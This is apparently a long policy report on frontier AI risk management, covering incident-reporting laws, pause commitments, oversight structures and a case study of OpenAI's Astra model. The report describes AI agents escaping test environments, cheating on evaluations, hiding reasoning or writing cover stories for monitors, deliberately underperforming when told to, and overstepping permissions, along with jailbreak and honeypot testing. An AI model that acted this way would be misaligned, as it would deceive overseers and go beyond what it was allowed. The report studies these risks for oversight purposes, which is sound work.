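OpenAI's incident plan covers problems that come to light through monitors, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how serious it is. A response team then contains it and investigates its cause, scope and effects. The plan calls for a written review afterwards only "if needed", which is too weak. The Hugging Face break-in followed several smaller events that each deserved a review.

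The most serious monitoring alerts page the safety, security and research teams together. Each team alone may understand only part of the problem, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's new rules cover who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but the company hasn't published which roles hold these powers.

A sound rule would let any on-call responder stop a run but require someone outside the research team to approve the restart. A stop is easy to reverse, but restarting too early can repeat the harm. OpenAI followed this logic after the September case, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while staff found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

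OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a voluntary process in September for deciding which incidents to make public, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. These are good rules for learning from near misses, but people inside the company still decide what to disclose.

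### What developers must report by law

California, New York and the European Union have each set reporting duties for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Place | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force since January 2026) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
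| New York (RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027) | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU (Code of Practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

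Under the Code, companies must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so it is debatable whether it qualified. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better, but European rules may not have covered the main model, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

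The deadlines mostly run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring learns of incidents later and its deadlines fall later too. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this a day later, well within any of these limits, but the agents had first reached the internet in May. California partly addresses this delay by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

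No regulator appears to have published a record of the reports it has received. California's emergency office must produce yearly summaries from January 2027, but these will be anonymous and combined, so readers won't be able to compare companies. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes. That number isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's six voluntary reports, since one report may cover many similar events. Until regulators publish counts by company, the public may learn more about how often such incidents happen from court filings than from the reporting laws.

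## Deciding whether to proceed: pause commitments, decision rights and independent checks

After testing a model and its safeguards, a company has to compare the residual risk with its risk tolerance and decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain users, delay it or stop work on it. The company in the invented hospital example tolerates 0.01 added attacks a year. Suppose its staff estimate that a new model would add 0.04 a year even with safeguards. If vetting users would prevent four fifths of those attacks, a restricted release would add 0.008 and meet the tolerance. If a better classifier could prevent as many, the company could delay the release until engineers had built it. If neither measure would reduce the risk enough, the company would have to stop work on the model.

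The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the 0.04, and that person may know that a lower figure would let the launch go ahead on time. This problem is worse because the companies have not set risk tolerances, so the people who decide on a release can also decide, model by model, how much risk is acceptable. It therefore matters a great deal who these people are and who can overrule them.

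### Who decides at each company

The entries for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy, and those for xAI come from its August 2025 framework. The OpenAI entries come mainly from its April 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta come from their February 2025 frameworks, which both companies have since revised.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto | Who audits |
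|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Outside firm checks procedures about once a year; outside experts review some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Outsiders, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
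| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the safety case | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The same councils, by withholding approval | None apparent |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Senior leaders | None apparent | None apparent |
| xAI | Staff who own particular risks | Not stated | None apparent | None apparent |

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group know the most about the risk but can only advise. Leadership "can approve or reject" their recommendations, according to the company, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that this committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. This gives them a veto on paper, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants,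 and doubts that the advisory group, the committee or the board would object successfully. This is a prediction, since the essay gives no case in which one of them tried and failed, but OpenAI has published no case that contradicts it.

Anthropic gives the final decision to two people, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties include approving decisions about developing and releasing models, which suggests that either of the two could block a release. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They can still object, but by then the model may already be in use.

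Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The gap is widest at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found nothing that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

### How the promises to pause have changed

If a company can't make its safeguards strong enough, only a pause can keep risk below its tolerance. SaferAI's researchers therefore expect every framework to include a commitment to pause. Anthropic's was the best known. Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had taken measures to keep the risk acceptable.

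Version 3 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The old rule was a promise to stop, but its actual wording was weaker than that, because "acceptable" leaves much more room than "certain".

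The current version makes firm commitments to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
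- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. It also commits to try to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but this third commitment doesn't necessarily involve a delay. The firm commitments also depend on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model has crossed the research threshold or soon will. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

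In April 2026, Anthropic stated explicitly in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The change responded to readers who had found the policy unclear, but it added no obligation, since any company is free to pause.

Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic therefore replaced its promise to pause at about the point when a model was close enough to the threshold to test it. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the promise because it was about to take effect.

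OpenAI's strongest commitment is to "halt further development" when a model reaches its Critical level, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified the measures, even if it had not implemented them. The framework partly closes this gap by also requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is still in development, though OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. The company has since rated one model, Astra, as Critical, after pausing some of its training in August.

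If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, but it must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues for this clause, although it expresses doubt that OpenAI will keep the promise. It argues that a company with no such clause has a reason to insist that its safeguards are adequate even when they aren't. The clause lets OpenAI admit that its safeguards are inadequate without breaking its own rules.

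Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for a hold on development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, although the company could add further precautions instead. By February 2025, the framework said that whether Google adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition could apply simply because other companies had promised less, so it is broader than OpenAI's clause, under which OpenAI may relax its requirements only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

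Under its February 2025 framework, Meta was to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" made this commitment depend on competitors' models, because a model that only matched one already on the market would not meet the condition. In at least one of its scenarios, Meta's April 2026 framework instead compares attackers who have the model with attackers who have no frontier AI. This is an improvement because a rival's release no longer makes Meta's model look less dangerous.

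The table shows what it would take for an outsider to prove that Anthropic or OpenAI had broken a commitment.

| Commitment | Operative words | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No training or release "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | Training a model that Anthropic agrees could cause a catastrophe, without those measures |
| Anthropic, July 2026, with a clear lead | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Continuing without a strong argument that the risk is contained |
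| Anthropic, July 2026, with a careless rival close behind | "would strongly consider pausing" | Almost nothing, because leaders only have to consider it |
| OpenAI, April 2025, at Critical | "halt further development" | Continuing before specifying the safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025, after a rival's risky release | "more protective than the other AI developer" | Safeguards no better than the rival's |

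### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic made the change mainly because it fears that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. One executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

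In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He believes that a careful company at the frontier can improve the others. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

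The disagreement depends on how rivals and their governments would respond to a lone pause, as an example with invented figures shows. Four companies each serve a quarter of all users. The careful company's models cause 0.5 units of harm a year and each rival's models cause 1, so the total is 3.5. If the careful company shuts down its service and its users move to the rivals, the total rises to 4, which is the kind of outcome Anthropic fears. But if the pause led the rivals or their governments to cut the harm per user by more than an eighth, the total would fall below 3.5.

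Critics worry that a careful company could also influence its rivals for the worse. Suppose it stays in business but drops its promise to pause, and its rivals relax and cause a fifth more harm. The total is then 4.1, slightly worse than after the lone pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't. If Amodei is right that companies copy good practices from Anthropic, they could copy a weaker promise too.

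The example covers only misuse, where the harm moves with users when they switch to a rival's model. The case for pausing alone is stronger when the danger comes from training or internal use. If Anthropic stops a training run because the model might escape, no rival takes over that run, so the danger it posed is gone. A rival might still build a similar model later, but until then there is one fewer dangerous model. A company could therefore promise to stop unsafe training whatever its competitors do, and attach conditions only to its promises about release.

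In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different objection to the argument about influence. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. This is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can still set an example. This weakens the case for staying in front, although neither side can measure how much Anthropic has changed its rivals' behaviour.

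A board member defended version 3 of Anthropic's policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, because he expected to want something different later. The same concern is a reason to make pause commitments early, before a valuable model exists. Anthropic could keep most of its flexibility by promising to apply any weaker version of its policy only to models whose training started after the change.

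### What each independent check adds

Suppose a week before a launch, staff lower their estimate of residual risk from 0.04 added attacks a year to 0.01, exactly the company's tolerance. They may have found an error or given in to pressure. Several kinds of check could help establish which, and each is likely to catch something the others miss.

An executive risk officer would ask decision-makers for their reasons before they decide. This only works if the officer's pay and prospects don't depend on the launch. The median company in the SaferAI study scored 0% for having such an officer, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. However, Anthropic's officer carries out the policy, interprets it, proposes changes to it and approves decisions under it. Campos and colleagues want a chief risk officer who owns no risks, but Anthropic's officer is closer to a risk owner and would find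 it hard to challenge their own decisions.

Internal auditors would check the records and might find that staff had skipped a test, or had changed the figure without the approval that the policy requires. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. This would be one of the easier gaps to close, because listed companies already have internal auditors for their finances. These low scores also help to explain why governance had the widest gap of the study's four areas. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75%.

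Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy shows the value and the limits of such checks. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders would probably never have discovered either problem. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but a company that has broken its own rule should need independent approval to relax it.

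A board committee can overrule the chief executive, which a risk officer usually can't do. But it relies mostly on managers for information. If it sees only the final estimate of 0.01, it has no reason to object, so it also needs to see earlier estimates and any written dissent. Anthropic sends its board and the Trust the internal feedback on each Risk Report, which is good practice, but it does so after the decision.

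Outside auditors don't depend on the company for their careers, and they can compare it with other developers. How useful their audit is depends on what the company asks them to check. Anthropic commissions a review roughly once a year that focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the example, that reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed the form with 0.01 on it, but wouldn't assess whether 0.01 was correct.

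Anthropic also has a process for outside review of the substance of its reports, and it gives reviewers stronger terms than OpenAI and Google give their testers. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers get 30 days to comment and may publish anything except confidential information. They may also publish criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But Anthropic must hold a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusion. Reviewers also receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and says it may eventually require this.

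OpenAI, by contrast, has narrowed its written commitment to outside audits. Its original framework promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored that promise, then replaced it in April 2025 with a commitment to outside review when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The essay calls the new wording weaker but more honest. Both companies are among those that have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

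Embedded evaluators, a newer idea, are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. In the example, an embedded evaluator might be present when staff changed the figure, whereas an auditor would have to reconstruct the change months later. But evaluators who share an office with a team for a year may become reluctant to criticise it.

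The last check is a whistleblower channel, which matters most when the other checks have failed or the people running them haven't been told the truth. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unfounded ones. In February 2026 the company added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

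Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give all staff with ordinary clearance the complete Risk Report. The policy now guarantees the complete version to at least 200 employees, and other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reasons are its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Both are fair, but fewer people can now notice and report it if a redacted passage contradicts the report's conclusion.

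### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Companies can weaken a check by reorganising it, and outsiders find this hard to detect. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, apparently without job losses, and described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

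OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the statement to an earlier article on the story (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the statement.

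The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, since both describe separate leaders responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether those leaders still form a team, though this may partly depend on what counts as a team. For risk management, it matters more whether someone still combines their findings. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier combined a model's hacking ability, its willingness to cheat and missing monitors, so a specialist in only one of these could have missed the danger.

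A head of safety to whom every leader reports could do that work, so OpenAI's firm denial is relevant. But the denial leaves out how many people work on preparedness, whether they can still delay a launch, and who writes the combined assessment. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing those facts. A framework should also name the roles each step depends on, so that a company can't change those roles without changing the framework.

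### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two leading companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

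The sources doubted the usual evidence because, they said, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the staff who decide on a release may be relying on written reasoning that the model produced to satisfy them. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

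This is serious evidence, but it has limits. The sources are anonymous, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean 50 employees or 1,000. The report doesn't identify a model that a company released against the advice of its safety staff. Neither company disputed the account in the replies Axios printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

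Employees at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but it would not remove the dangers that led to the break-ins of 2026, all of which happened before release or during tests. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company whose strictest rules apply to release could avoid them by never releasing the model, while using it every day to build the next one. The decision to start using a model internally therefore needs the same named decision-maker, veto and outside check as a release.

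### Whether anyone has refused a release

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has also reportedly paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

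This is the strongest evidence so far that a leading developer will delay a release for safety without an order or an accident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

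The pause Anthropic has just started also weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading proves little and investors might react differently to a six-month pause.

However, the delay shows very little about how well the decision process works. Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required it, and the people who chose it can end it. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it doesn't seem to have published its criteria. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so the wait in Anthropic's trial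 is at most about a quarter as long.

The other known cases were also company decisions about a single model. Anthropic's managers chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April, although their main policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. No developer appears to have published a case in which a risk officer, a board committee or an auditor refused a release that management wanted.

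A powerful committee might never have to refuse anything, because staff who expect it to reject a model may fix the model before they submit it. But a committee with no influence would have the same record of approvals. Companies could help outsiders tell the two apart by publishing each year how many proposals the committee sent back, what changes it asked for and how long each release was delayed as a result. Publishing this would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

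Unexplained revisions make the problem worse. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a log of changes. Many frameworks also qualify important steps, including pauses, with phrases such as "as appropriate". A company with vague wording and unexplained revisions may still make good decisions, as Anthropic's delay suggests, but outsiders can't use its framework to predict those decisions or to object if the next one is different.

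## One model through the whole cycle: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defined its highest level of hacking ability, Critical, before any of its models had come near it. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach it, so OpenAI had to apply the threshold to a product it wanted to sell. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first public warning.

| Date in 2026 | Step of the cycle | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
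| 7 August | Analysis, then treatment | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and restricted work on Astra |
| 18 August | Treatment and governance | Reported a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest run, and announced a rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | Governance | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Analysis and governance | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
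| 3 September | Governance | Released Astra |
| 9 to 29 September | Monitoring | Corrected the system card and retested Astra for a new product |

### The first warning

OpenAI had largely completed the identification step before August because it already tracked cyberattack as a risk. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three disasters that misuse could cause: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. It also covers harm the model causes without a malicious user.

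In early August, a few days of tests and expert review suggested that Astra was much better at hacking than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it told the public the next day. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

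While this was still in doubt, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

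### The pause and the restart

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and connects the pause to the framework's commitment to stop at the Critical level. OpenAI's own account is less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it described the two-week pause as a step it took after the break-in to harden its training systems. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the pause's start and end dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pause was due to the Critical threshold.

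The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence of the threshold's effect, since OpenAI tied them directly to its finding about Astra. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still on hold because engineers hadn't moved them to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI intended to release. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, but it delayed future versions of Astra rather than the model released on 3 September. In the meantime, staff used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to check the safeguards.

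OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. Its promise to halt further development applies at Critical, so OpenAI never had to apply it to a model that already had the rating. This made little practical difference, because the company had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for three weeks. A bigger problem is that OpenAI had only outlined the new security requirements, so outsiders couldn't check whether the run met them. The new controls evidently still had gaps, since the research agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, 23 days after the restart.

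### How strong the evidence of Critical ability is

ExploitBench provides the weakest evidence. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

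OpenAI thinks prior exposure may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the target flaw, then succeeded with a different known flaw it recalled. The result is evidence that Astra can exploit publicly known flaws, but not that it can find new ones.

OpenAI's internal set contains 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's success rate on them was 31.5%. This isn't directly comparable with the 100% on ExploitBench, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and the newer flaws may be harder. But the newer set separates models much more clearly. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, scored 81.7% on ExploitBench and only 5.5% on the newer flaws.

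The test used only 20 flaws, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% margin of error of up to 20 percentage points either way. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is the test's most telling result because Astra couldn't have been recalling them from memory.

The expert assessments relate most directly to the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against that release. It also succeeded against a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

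Two successes show that the ability exists, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. However, it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short of the Critical rating. It chose the more cautious reading, which brought stricter requirements. This was probably its best decision in the case, although calling a model Critical also advertises how powerful it is.

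### What the safeguard tests can support

OpenAI tested Astra's own refusals, without the classifiers that also protect the public version, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because AI attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train Astra.

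Real attackers also adapt and try again. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight prompts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. The figure therefore shows that Astra resists known methods much better than Sol did, but not that it would resist a persistent attacker. On ordinary conversations about hacking, Astra did slightly worse than Sol, with an average safety score of 0.970 to Sol's 0.983, where 1 is fully safe.

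Four private firms tested the whole system and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that got round OpenAI's policies while leaving the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and staff then added protections against them. The internal search had the advantage of using the model's written reasoning and the safeguard policies, but its success still shows that the four firms' results don't prove that no serious jailbreak exists.

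For biology, SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so it also refused legitimate users more often.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with honeypots, which are decoys planted to see whether a model will attack them. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had tried to cheat on in July, and hid the answers in systems outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attacked the decoys in about 56% of runs, while Astra did not attack them in any.

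Astra also solved 1.3% of these tasks legitimately, which implies at least 75 runs. If the runs were independent, zero attacks in 75 would rule out a true attack rate above about 4% with 95% confidence. The result is more meaningful because OpenAI created no training tasks to match this test, but the test used only two kinds of decoy in one kind of task.

The UK AI Security Institute got a very different result from a similar test. It simulated difficult hacking tasks in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

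Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. This isn't very reassuring, because Claude Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated while it was breaking into real systems. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's thoughts about simulation affected what it did, and was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

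Together, the two tests suggest that Astra respects limits much better than Sol does, but that its compliance still depends heavily on how clearly people state them. Customers who use Astra as an agent should write down what is off limits, as Anthropic now requires of its outside testers.

### A model that is harder to monitor

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven important facts about the launch, including that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. In one test, OpenAI gave models odd instructions about their written reasoning, such as to think only about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, while Sol did so 16.1% of the time.

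This makes some of the evidence of good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used the models' written reasoning to identify serious misbehaviour. Astra got 34 serious flags and Sol got 73, but a model that writes down less of its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving better.

If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases, it must have caught only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. That would be a very large drop, so Astra's behaviour probably improved, but perhaps by less than the fall in flags.

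Low scores on capability tests are also harder to trust. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this. Because Astra was following instructions, the test is no evidence that it has ever deliberately done badly on its own.

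The Critical rating for hacking doesn't depend on this, since a model can't get a high score by underperforming, but OpenAI's other ratings do. OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical for biological and chemical risks because the model scored below the Critical mark on all four tests. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set preliminary pass marks for them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It rated Astra below High for automated AI research, although the model solved about 32 of 41 real problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days.

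Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception. In 41% or 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

OpenAI was confident enough to release Astra despite these findings because the model had respected safety and security limits better than Sol in its alignment tests. It also pointed out that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Monitors that also see the model's actions did much better in some of these tests, and they caught every successful attack when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoys. OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that models behave well. That limit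 could be a useful key control indicator, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it.

### Release and the weeks after

OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were good enough for release, while a new round of red-teaming was still under way. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leaders decided, using an internal report that is public only in summary.

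OpenAI released Astra in stages. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For this kind of work, OpenAI therefore relies mainly on checking who the users are. It also requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

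Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limits and added that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. On 22 September it published results from an updated honeypot test. Sol attacked the decoys in 59.6% of runs, while Astra again never attacked them.

A week later OpenAI launched dots, agents powered by Astra that stay on and start work without a new request each time. OpenAI tested them separately, as the monitoring step requires when a model gets a new use. In one test, an agent had to keep track of changing permissions over a series of tasks. It moderately overstepped its permission in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe cases, but the increase matters because people will use these agents for far more than ten tasks.

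### How the case compares with the full cycle

The threshold worked well at the start. OpenAI disclosed its doubts within a day and accepted delays to its research. Without a written threshold, staff worried about the August results would first have had to persuade managers that hacking ability was a reason to stop work.

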